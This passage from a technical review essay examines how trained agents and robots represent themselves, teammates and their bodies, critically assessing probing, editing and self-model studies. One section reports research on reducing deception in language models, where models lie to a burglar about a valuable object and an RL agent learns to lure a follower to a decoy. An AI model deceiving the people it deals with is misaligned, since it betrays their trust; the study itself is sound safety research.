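If the directions $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common, the network holds separate variables. It has a self-other code if $a = c + m$ and $b = c + o$, where $c$ represents having the flag, $m$ the agent, and $o$ its teammate. To distinguish the two, researchers could fit a probe on games in which only the agent carries the flag. In a network with a self-other code, the probe will partly respond when the teammate carries it. They could also replace $m$ with $o$, which should make the agent act as though its teammate had the flag. Fitting a separate probe for each carrier can't distinguish them, because both probes would succeed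 in either network.

### Who has the flag?

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, on a map that changed from game to game. Pairs of trained agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players.

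The team used 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?", to find out what the agents represented. Some concerned the past or the future, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate or was about to enter the enemy base. For each fact, the team fitted a logistic probe to the agent's internal state. Facts about the past were especially easy to decode. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

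During training, the agents first gained knowledge of their own base, then of the opponent's base and of picking up the flag, and later of tagging opponents and of their teammate's situation. Nobody trained them to represent any of this, and their knowledge improved over training, so random wiring can't be the whole explanation. But the order may reflect exposure as much as any priority of self over others, since every player starts the game in its own base. Players can also see their own team and flag status on the screen, so an agent may need little more than the current picture to tell whether it has the flag.

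The team also found a single neuron that was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many units after 45,000 games and was concentrated in one neuron by about 200,000. The neuron distinguishes "my teammate has it" from "I have it", but it looks more like a separate variable than part of a self-other code, because a unit for having the flag in general would also respond when the agent held it. Other units could still encode what the two cases have in common.

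Without an experiment that silences the neuron, it is unclear whether the agents used it. Following a teammate who has the flag is the behaviour that most obviously needs the neuron, and it became common midway through training, then mostly disappeared.

### Fallen teammates

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used similar probes on agents that played two against two with simulated human bodies. Each agent received all of its own joint angles and balance signals. It received much less about the other players, mainly the positions of their hands, feet and pelvis relative to itself. Each agent therefore had separate inputs for itself and for others from the start.

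The team fitted each probe twice, once to the agent's recurrent state and once to its last five raw observations. The comparison shows which facts the network makes easier or harder to decode. "I am on the ground" was easy to decode from the raw observations and just as easy from the recurrent state. "My teammate has fallen" was harder to decode from the recurrent state than from the raw observations, while "I am closest to the ball" and "my teammate is closest to the ball" were both easier.

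The network seems to have kept information about each agent according to how useful it was. A fallen agent has to get up but can do little about a fallen teammate, so the two falls are not equally useful to represent. But two agents that divide the work need to know which of them is nearer the ball. If the network had a single representation of falling and a tag for who had fallen, one would expect it to preserve the agent's own fall and its teammate's about equally well, which it did not.

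Liu and colleagues also tested whether the policy used information about the other players. They moved one object $b$ to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed:

$$D(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{b'}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_{b})\big)\big]$$

Here $s_{b'}$ is the same scene as $s_b$ with the object moved, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. After five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, the ratios had fallen to less than 5 for the teammate and about 10 for an opponent. The agents had learned to take other players into account. They also passed more often and crowded round the ball less. But the researchers changed what the agent saw, not its memory,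 so the test does not show how the network stores the difference between one player and another.

### Predicting a hero's next minute

In the computer game *Dota 2*, two teams of five "heroes" fight to invade each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled each hero on its team with its own LSTM, trained by self-play. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) used decoders to predict from the LSTMs' memories where a hero would go, whether it would soon kill or die, which enemy buildings it would attack, and how its wealth would rank among its teammates'.

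The team trained the agents on slices of 34 seconds, so the event to be predicted often lay outside the slice. For each kind of event, the decoder's target was therefore

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. An event $T$ steps away gives a target of $\gamma^T$. With their value of $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$, that is 0.89 at 100 steps and 0.37 at 900. At the end of a slice, the decoder's own prediction stood in for the missing $y_{t+1}$, just as a value function learns by bootstrapping.

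During a match against the world champions, OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the enemy's central towers 55 seconds before it was about to succeed. In another game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agents planned their objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

The decoders cannot establish that the heroes planned ahead. They were multi-layer networks that could infer a likely future from facts about the present. A hero with little health and three enemies around it will probably die, and a decoder can learn this even if the hero's network never did. In one sequence, the predicted risk of death rose sharply and then fell as the hero escaped, which fits a running estimate of danger at least as well as it fits a plan. The team also did not alter a hero's memory to test whether it would head for a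 different tower.

Predictions of the hero's own team's objectives stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives improved until the last version, 56,000. Perhaps an agent's memory contains its own side's intentions as soon as they form, whereas the agent has to infer the enemy's from a partial view. However, the decoders for each hero read that hero's own LSTM, so the design had already determined which future belonged to which hero.

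### "What would my goal be if I had done that?"

The enemy in those self-play games ran the same kind of policy as the hero, so each network's own weights were a fairly good model of its enemy. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method that deliberately uses the agent's own policy to model the other player.

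The agent's policy takes three inputs: the state of the game with the agent's own location marked, the agent's own goal, and its guess at the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network with the roles swapped. It marks the other player's location as "self", puts the guess where its own goal usually goes, and searches for the goal that best explains what the other player just did:

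$$\tilde z_{\text{other}} = \arg\max_{z}\; \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}},\, z,\, z_{\text{self}}\big)$$

After each move, the agent adjusts its guess about the other player's goal, taking about ten small steps towards the goal that makes the player's behaviour most likely under the agent's own policy. If the other player walks past an orange coin to reach a blue one, the guess shifts towards blue, because the agent's own policy makes that move likely when the goal is blue.

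In the coin game, 12 coins of three colours lie on a grid, and each of two players has a secret colour. Their shared reward is the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins collected in their two colours, minus the square of the number collected in the third. Collecting all 12 coins would earn 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, half as much as collecting only the eight useful ones. Agents with the new method learned to take more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless colour. Three kinds of comparison agent took equal numbers of both, even though two of the three could predict the partner's next move about half the time. Evidently, an agent can predict some of its partner's moves without representing the partner's goal in a form its policy can use.

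In a competitive game where two players needed the same scarce ingredients, the method won about 75% to 80% of games against the comparison agents. In a third game, one player had to hold open the door to the other's goal. The method's advantage was smaller there because the agent had to learn both roles before it could recognise the other player's role. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in about 60% to 80% of episodes.

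This is a self-other code of the kind described above, since one set of weights represents having a goal and the placement of the inputs indicates whose goal it is. But engineers built it in, including the marker identifying the agent's own figure. The method also assumes that others act as the agent would, so an agent that always takes the nearest coin first would misread one that prefers the edge of the board. Raileanu and colleagues list differences between players as future work and note that the repeated searching slows training.

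### Pulling self and other together

Self Other-Modeling uses the similarity between players to understand them. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio (2024) instead try to increase the similarity so that agents deceive less. They run a network on two matched inputs, one about itself and one about someone else, and train it to reduce the squared difference between its activations. They were inspired by empathy research in which unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's.

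For language models, the matched inputs were sentences such as "You intend to steal the {item}" and "Bob intends to steal the {item}", followed by the start of a recommendation to "yourself" or to Bob. In the test story, the model and a burglar called Bob both want a valuable object, and Bob asks which room it is in. An answer is deceptive if it names the room with a cheap object instead. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers to this story and, in the last column, to a second story about a treasure hunt. Before the training, all three models were deceptive in at least 99% of treasure hunts.

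| Model | Before | Asked to be honest | After overlap training | Treasure hunt, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 |

To check whether the training had erased distinctions the models need, the team told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought the object was. Two models still answered perfectly, and the third was right 95% of the time. The two larger models' scores on a general conversation test fell slightly.

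It is less clear that the models learned honesty. In the burglar story, the room with the valuable object is both the honest answer to Bob and the answer the model would give itself, so a model that had only learned to recommend that room to everyone would get the same score. A story in which Bob asks for the cheap object would distinguish honesty from that rule. The evidence that overlap increased is also uneven. In Gemma, the average difference across one type of layer did not change, and the team found a reduction only after examining another type. Carauleanu and colleagues note that a model might give inconsistent answers only on the trained sentences, or deceive itself as well as others.

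Their reinforcement learning experiment has an even simpler explanation. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, while a red agent doesn't know and follows the blue one. The blue agent earns extra reward if the red agent gets trapped at the false landmark, so it learns to go there first as a decoy. The overlap training used a scene with the red agent out of view as the "self" input, and the same scene edited to put the red agent in view as the "other" input. A second term in the objective kept the blue agent's velocity close to its previous value.

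After this training, the blue agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, although deception was still rewarded. However, the two inputs differ only in whether the red agent is visible, so training the network to respond alike to both teaches it to ignore the red agent, and the blue agent can't lure a follower it ignores. The same reasoning applies to the team's finding that the degree of overlap distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones every time, given at least 500 episodes. An honest agent has no need to react to its follower, so its activations should change less when the follower appears.

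### What a chaser shares with its target

In these experiments, the researchers chose in advance what counted as self and other. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, published in *Nature*, started from activity alone. They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice as they interacted, and looked for patterns in one brain that rose and fell with patterns in the other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two animals' activity over time, the method finds the directions

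$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert = \lVert v\rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xu,\, Yv),$$

then further pairs of directions at right angles to the first. Those that correlate more than chance make up the "shared" part of each brain's activity, and the rest is "unique". In mice, the shared part reflected the behaviour of both animals, while the unique part reflected mainly the animal's own.

The team then trained pairs of artificial agents with separate recurrent networks. An "explorer" earned reward for visiting new tiles and a "chaser" for colliding with the explorer. A classifier could tell from each agent's recurrent state whether the partner was approaching or escaping, but not for agents trained without any reward for interacting. Those agents also had almost no shared activity, even when the researchers let them see each other, so common input alone doesn't produce shared activity. Chasers represented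 their partners more strongly than explorers did, and the chasers with the strongest representations also caught their partners more often.

The researchers next removed the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's state at every step, before the network chose an action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of activity at random had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the chaser used the information in those directions.

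"Shared" here means common to two networks, not that one network represents itself and its partner in the same way. Both agents can track the distance between chaser and explorer, and this would appear as shared activity even if neither agent had a term for itself. A chaser that loses track of "the explorer is three tiles to my left" will also catch the explorer less often. In the terms of the corridor example, an egocentric code would be enough to explain the result.

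(The same laboratory has since compared mice and artificial agents that learn to cooperate, and UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* quotes its leader, Weizhe Hong, on "striking parallels" between them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, take the question of synchrony to language models.)

### Which message was mine?

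Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, built a game in which two agents must each keep track of their own state and their partner's. Each agent's state is 0, 1 or 2. An agent sees its own state only at the first of ten steps and never sees its partner's. At each step it sends one of six arbitrary tokens or stays silent, and it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's.

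Linear probes recovered an agent's own state from its recurrent state with an accuracy of 1.000 at every step. Accuracy for the partner's state was 0.334 at the start, which is chance, and 0.999 by step two, after two rounds of messages. Wu and Xiao call these results expected, and the results may not even require training the recurrent network. Frozen random networks could hold a single bit for over a hundred steps in the experiment described earlier, so holding one of three values for nine steps should be easy. Once a partner has learned to announce its state, any network that retains the message also retains the state, and the probe can learn to decode it. Communication also raised the agents' accuracy on the partner-dependent action from 33% to 91%, which is better evidence that they used the information. Two separate variables would still be enough to produce this behaviour, since one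 state arrives through the agent's own observation and the other through the message channel.

The researchers gave each agent an extra input that echoed its last message, and corrupted a quarter of the echoes. Agents received a small penalty for speaking, so they often stayed silent. When the echo differed from what an agent had sent, the agent became more likely to speak at the next step. A probe could read the message the agent had meant to send from its recurrent state with perfect accuracy, but could read the message it had actually transmitted only 75% of the time. The agent therefore had the information it needed to compare the echo with its intended message.

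Wu and Xiao then trained new agents with different versions of the extra input. The table shows how much the probability of speaking changed when they altered one message the agent received.

| Extra input | Own message altered | Partner's message altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own last message | +0.231 | −0.001 |
| The agent's own message from a different episode | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| Both agents' last messages, unlabelled and in random order | +0.235 | +0.070 |

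The second row shows that agents don't respond to just any stream of plausible tokens. The third row matters most here because the input no longer labels which message is the agent's own. This is a verbal version of finding one's own figure among the four identical ones on the screen, and an agent can solve it the same way, by checking which candidate matches what it just did.

The change in speaking doesn't quite prove that the agents did this, because an agent could follow the rule "speak again if the message I meant to send is in neither slot" without deciding which slot is its own. A better sign is that these agents learned about their partners' states nearly as well as agents with labelled inputs did. To do so, they had to avoid mistaking their own message for their partner's.

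Even then, the agents may have divided the vocabulary between them, which would spare them from having to remember what they had said. With six tokens and only three states, one agent could use only the first three tokens and the other only the last three, so each token would identify its sender. Training the same agents with only three tokens would remove that option. If they still learned their partners' states from unlabelled messages, they would have to be telling their own messages from their partners' by remembering their own actions.

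## What control policies learn about their own body and moves, 2018–2026

An agent that recognizes its own message by remembering what it sent relies on the link between its commands and their results, and a robot can use the same link to learn about its body. If it commands its knee to bend by ten degrees and the knee bends by six, the motor may be weak, the load heavy or the ground in the way. The robots of 2006 to 2015 made such inferences with software engineers had written for the purpose, and later robots make them with explicit neural models of their bodies. Most of the policies in this section had neither. Training rewarded them only for turning a block, walking or solving a puzzle, so anything they learned about themselves was a by-product.

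### Why varied training rewards finding out

Robot policies usually train in simulation. No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers vary the simulated friction, masses and motor strengths, and in some projects the shape of the body, from one episode to the next. This is called domain randomisation. A policy that works in all the versions has a fair chance of working on the real robot.

The policy usually doesn't receive the settings of the current episode, so it gains by working them out. Suppose a motor moves a finger either 1 or 2 centimetres per unit of command, with equal probability, and keeps the same strength for the whole episode. The policy sees only the distance left to a mark. It has 6 centimetres to go and one command left. Without memory, it has to choose one command $u$ for both cases, and the best choice minimises

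$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u-6)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2u-6)^2,$$

which gives $u = 3.6$. The finger then stops 2.4 centimetres short or overshoots by 1.2. A policy with memory can look back one step. If its last command was 1 and the distance shrank from 7 to 6, the motor is weak and the right command is 6. If the distance shrank from 8 to 6, the motor is strong and the right command is 3. Training never asks for an estimate of the motor's strength, but a network that forms one earns more reward.

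If a policy always trains on the same body, with the same motor, training can build the right commands into its weights, and memory adds nothing. But a policy that trains on many bodies has to identify the current one as it acts and encode the result in its activity.

A robot finger with a normal motor pushing a heavy block moves much like one with a weak motor pushing a light block, and the right command may be the same in both cases. A policy can therefore adapt very well without representing whether the cause of slow movement lies in its body, the object or the ground.

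### A block, a cube and a broken joint

OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports that a policy with an LSTM made a median of 13 successful turns in a row over ten trials on the real hand. Two policies without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5. Both kinds of policy did equally well when trained in a simulation without randomisation, which suggests that memory helped by letting the policy identify the properties that varied. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, researchers could predict from its LSTM state whether the block was larger or smaller than average, with 80% accuracy.

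Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used a harder object and automatically widened the range of simulated physics as the policy improved. They tested whether the LSTM state encoded four quantities: the cube's size, its mass, the strength of gravity and the length of the simulator's time step. Their probes had a hidden layer of 64 units, making them more powerful than linear probes. At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than chance. Their accuracy soon passed 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The memory of a block-turning policy, which tosses the block around, held more information about mass. The team suggests that mass matters less to a hand that flips a cube deliberately.

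None of these four quantities is a property of the hand. The study also didn't include an untrained network with the same experience for comparison. It comes closest by comparing four stages of training with increasingly wide ranges of physics, across which accuracy for the block's size rose from 68% to 83%. But the later policies also handled the block better, so they may have received better evidence about its size.

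The evidence about the body is behavioural. In 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips, the first flip took longest, and the average time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. When the team wiped the LSTM state partway through, the next flip took longer again, so the policy had been using something in its memory. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply, then gradually declined.

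A falling failure rate is weak evidence of learning, because a trial ends when the policy fails. Suppose half the trials lose a joint whose absence causes a failure on 20% of flips, and the other half lose one that causes a failure on 2%. The overall rate starts at 11%. After ten flips, most of the badly affected trials have ended, and the rate is about 4% without any learning. Akkaya and colleagues avoided this problem in their timing results by counting only trials that reached 50 flips. Hands with a joint disabled from the start still got faster, so the policy seems to adapt while controlling a damaged hand. But it was also learning about the cube. To separate the two, researchers could wipe the policy's memory some time after breaking a joint and compare the setback with that of an intact hand.

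### Half a second of walking

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, gave a four-legged robot a separate network for identifying its situation. Training has two stages:

1. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 true settings into a code of eight numbers, which the walking policy receives. Twelve settings are motor strengths, three give the weight and position of a load, and two give the friction and height of the ground. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
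2. A second network learns to estimate the code $z_t$ from the last half-second of sensor readings and commands, by minimising $\lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert^2$.

On the real robot, the policy uses the estimate. Engineers built in this identification by supplying a training target for it, but training determined what the eight numbers would mean.

The policy depends on the code. In simulated tests it succeeded in 73.5% of runs with the estimated code, 76.2% with the true code and 52.1% without the estimator. A version that estimated the 17 settings directly succeeded in 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues point out that some settings have interchangeable effects, which makes their exact values hard to recover, and that the robot doesn't need those values as long as the code leads to the right action.

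The code probably contains rather little about the motors. Training varied their strength by only 10% in either direction, whereas the load ranged from 0 to 6 kilograms on a 12-kilogram robot and the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5. The study's main analysis of the code during walking also concerns the ground. The team wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily sheet. Two of the eight numbers changed when it began to slip, and they stayed changed after it had recovered its rhythm. The main results include no matching experiment with a weakened motor. (A load is a borderline case. It is not part of the robot, but it moves with the body and alters the result of every command.)

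### A hundred thousand bodies

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, without giving it a description of the robot it was controlling. The policy is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it can use a record of recent timesteps, covering up to 18 seconds in one configuration. This memory persisted between attempts during training, so the policy could use what it learned from a fall to earn reward in later attempts.

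The team tested the policy on ten simulated copies of existing robots that it had not trained on. The scores measure the distance covered towards a goal, with a maximum of 1.

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a biped without ankles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LocoFormer | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GRU with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
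| Transformer trained on the test robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A long record of experience helped more than a correct description of the body's geometry. That makes sense if the description leaves out motor strength and weight distribution, which also determine what a command does.

The researchers then changed real robots while the policy controlled them. When they locked one knee of a walking quadruped, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds, although no robot in training had three legs. A wheeled robot switched from rolling to walking when they locked its wheels, and switched back when they released them. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely enough to move forward. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked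 steadily on its third. These are demonstrations without success rates, but the robots adapted much faster than the 2006 robot, which needed hours to diagnose a shortened leg.

These tests changed the body but not the ground, so they are better evidence about the body than OpenAI's probes or the oily sheet. The policy might still have registered only that some commands had stopped working, without linking the problem to a leg. Moving the robot to a different floor just after it adapts to the locked knee could test this. Its first steps there should already be three-legged if its memory records a fault in the leg, but it should return to its normal gait and stumble if its memory records a difficult floor.

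The team also averaged the output of the network's second layer over 4,096 runs with four kinds of humanoid. The averages were similar during the first second but formed separate clusters by the fifth second. Liu and colleagues interpret the clusters as stable internal models of each body. But robots that walk differently also send different joint readings, which alone could make the network's activity diverge. Running the same readings through an untrained network would show how much of the clustering comes from the input. Giving one robot the memory of another, as researchers have done with navigation agents, would show whether the policy uses the information in the clusters.

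### A "self" that stays put

LocoFormer learned one task with many bodies, whereas a study from Columbia University used one body and several tasks. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) propose that the self is whatever stays the same in a mind while its skills change. They imagine throwing two people into a swimming pool, one with decades of varied movement experience and one who has only ever done a single task. The first should pick up swimming more quickly, because they have learned to separate what is particular to each task from what is common to all of them, namely their own body.

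Unlike the self-modelling robot that Lipson helped to build in 2006, these robots had no self-model. A simulated quadruped learned to walk, wiggle (turn on the spot) and bob (hop up and down), in that order, for 50 cycles. Each phase began with the policy weights from the last. There were ten such runs, and eight control runs in which the quadruped trained only on walking for the same number of phases. Other controls trained only on wiggling or only on bobbing. A six-legged robot cycled through the same behaviours, and a robotic arm cycled through sets of manipulation tasks, such as hammering and closing a tap.

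The analysis compares the network before and after each switch of behaviour:

1. Run both networks on the same set of sensor readings and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Link two neurons in a network if the absolute cosine similarity of their activity is at least 0.7 (the threshold for the quadruped). Neurons connected by links form a group.
3. Match each neuron with a counterpart in the other network, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the greatest overall similarity.
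4. Give each matched pair a persistence score $p$, the average of two similarities. One compares the neurons' activity, and the other compares their patterns of co-activation with other neurons.
5. Call the largest group the "self" and everything else the "task" group.

The percentage change of a neuron is $100(1-p)$. Over 916 switches, the gap between the average changes of the two groups was

$$\Delta = C_{\text{task}} - C_{\text{self}} = 16.9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

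The "self" group grew early in training and then levelled off at about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In the walking-only networks, the largest group stayed small, and it was hardly more persistent than the rest in the first layer and only modestly more persistent in the second. The hexapod and the arm also developed a large group that changed less than the rest.

The 16.9-point gap is between two parts of the networks that learned several behaviours, not between those networks and the controls. The study's p-value for the gap, about $10^{-5956}$, treats 916 switches from ten runs as independent, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues warn against reading it literally. The gap is consistent, but the method may produce part of it. Neurons in a large group have similar activity, so each has many near-duplicates to match with and a wrong match makes little difference,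 while a neuron with unusual activity has none. Applying the same analysis to networks from different runs, which share no training history, would show how much of the gap is unrelated to persistence.

### Freezing and damaging the group

The team also tested whether a neuron's group matters when the network learns its next behaviour. In the freezing test, they froze the incoming weights of the same number of neurons in either the "self" or the "task" group. In the lesion test, they replaced the weights of up to 40 neurons per layer with new random ones. They compared the rewards of pairs of runs that differed only in which group they had altered.

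| Test | Pairs | Which did better | Median advantage | Mean advantage | Bootstrap support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing | 594 | Networks with the "self" frozen | 1.6% | 1.9% | 92.7% |
| Lesion | 504 | Networks with the "task" group damaged | 0.6% | 2.6% | 91.3% |

The last column gives the share of bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the existing results, that favour the prediction, not the share of pairs that went the predicted way. Between 7% and 9% of the samples did not favour it, so neither result meets the customary 95% standard. A second analysis, which ranked the runs within each type of switch, put support above 99%. The effects are small in both analyses.

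The freezing result nearly follows from the group's definition, since freezing the neurons that change least during learning should do the least harm. The lesion result is more informative. Damaging this group did slightly more harm, even though its many near-duplicates should have helped it withstand damage, so the network does seem to rely on it.

### The body or everything else that stayed the same

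The network may not be relying on a representation of its body. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues write that "the only commonality to every task is the agent itself", but the quadruped's flat ground, gravity, friction and sensors also stayed the same across tasks. Neurons that respond when the torso is tipping over would be useful for walking, wiggling and bobbing, so they would change little between tasks. Networks that learn several related tasks often develop a layer of general-purpose features like these. In the quadruped, the group was also largest in the first layer, where one would expect such features.

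The researchers anticipate this objection. They say that a "generic shared backbone" would persist through change, but would not also help the same body to act across all three behaviours, as their group does. It is hard to see why not. If a shared layer extracts the height of the torso and the speed of the joints, every behaviour can use it, and damage to it will harm them all. The reply therefore doesn't distinguish a self from a shared layer. (The study does not claim that its robots are conscious, only that they meet a minimal definition of a self as continuity through change in one physical agent.)

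A better test would change which things stay constant. If a network learned to walk in three different bodies, one after another, the same analysis would very likely find a largest stable group and label it the "self", even though the task had stayed the same and the body had not. Researchers could continue training the existing networks, lengthening the quadruped's legs in some runs and altering gravity or friction in others. If the group specifically encodes the body, it should reorganise when the legs change and stay much the same when the surroundings change. A layer of general features should change to a similar degree in both cases. A probe can't settle the matter because leg length never varied in these experiments, so there are no differences to predict. The researchers suggest testing robots with damaged or altered bodies in future.

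### Coming moves, written on the board

A policy's next moves are also facts about the policy. The decoders predicted what OpenAI Five's heroes would do next, but they didn't show whether the heroes had planned anything, because nobody altered the heroes' memories to test this. Researchers have since altered the memories of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

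The agents use a design called DRC, with three recurrent layers that each update three times before every move. Their recurrent state is laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. They learned from reward alone, without a world model.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed the agent's internal state for two facts about each square: from which direction, if ever, the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction, if ever, the agent will next push a box off it. Linear probes that read only the 32 numbers one layer holds for that square did far better than probes that read the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes switch to a longer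 path when the first one turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded routes came to match its later moves more closely.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. At each square $(x,y)$ they wanted to change, they added the probe's vector $w_k$ for the answer $k$ to the agent's state:

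$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers wrote "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
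| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This meets most of the conditions for showing that an agent uses a representation. The researchers predicted a specific behaviour, the agent usually produced it, and random edits were much less effective, though their results varied widely.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC agent and tested it on standard, difficult levels. Their probe predicted the directions of box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the state to change a box's direction worked in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if success with any alternative direction counted. Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7% and 21% of cases by the same measures. The second result seems to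 contradict the table above, but the tests differed. Bush's levels had an alternative route built in, and the edits covered several squares and continued over many steps. On the difficult levels, the edits changed a single square, while the rest of the state still held the old plan.

The same study found that the agent often paces in circles before making a push. The decoded plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times, so pacing gives the network extra time to compute. When the researchers rewarded standing still slightly more than moving, the agent replaced some of its pacing with waiting.

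*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, explains much of the trouble with the agent's own direction. The team read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. A high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The team classified 59 channels as carrying routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced it by 41.3%.

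Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's next move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on the earlier probe. The probe's edits were less precise because it gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to test moves on which the agent was pushing a box, since it uses these channels only when it isn't pushing one.

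Because the channels are simple, the team could read from the weights how the network builds its plan. Activity in a "right" channel spreads to the next square on the right, so the weights encode where a push to the right takes a box. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes leave the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. These mechanisms amount to part of a forward model of the agent's moves, and they emerged from training on reward. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

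The plan contains more information about the boxes than about the agent. Only the agent can move boxes, so the network doesn't need to represent who makes each push. In some examples, Bush and colleagues removed the agent's figure from the board, and the network still planned routes for the boxes.

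## Neural models of a robot's whole body, 2019–2026

The Sokoban agents learned part of how their moves work because it helped them earn reward. The self-models in this section are all built in instead, because engineers trained networks specifically to predict a robot's body or its movements. Over the period, engineers needed to give the networks less and less information about the body in advance.

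The four-legged robot of 2006 inferred its body inside a physics simulator that engineers had written. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson of Columbia University replaced the simulator with a neural network. In their experiment, a robotic arm with four joints moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each (Evarts 2019, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*). After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within about four centimetres.

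Errors of that size matter more when each prediction starts from the previous one. The arm picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time when it could correct its position at every step, but 44% of the time when it relied on the network alone. After one part of the arm was replaced with a deformed one, the robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed work with little loss of performance.

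Kwiatkowski and Lipson called the model task-agnostic. It predicts the effects of commands, not which commands earn reward, so the arm could use it for other tasks, such as writing with a marker.

### More joints, more benefit

Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, tested whether a self-model helps more when the body is more complicated, using six simulated robots with different numbers of joints. Each robot moved at random while a network learned to predict its next sensor readings from the current ones and the command. A PPO agent then practised walking using only the network's predictions in place of sensor readings. A comparison agent learned directly from the same number of real observations.

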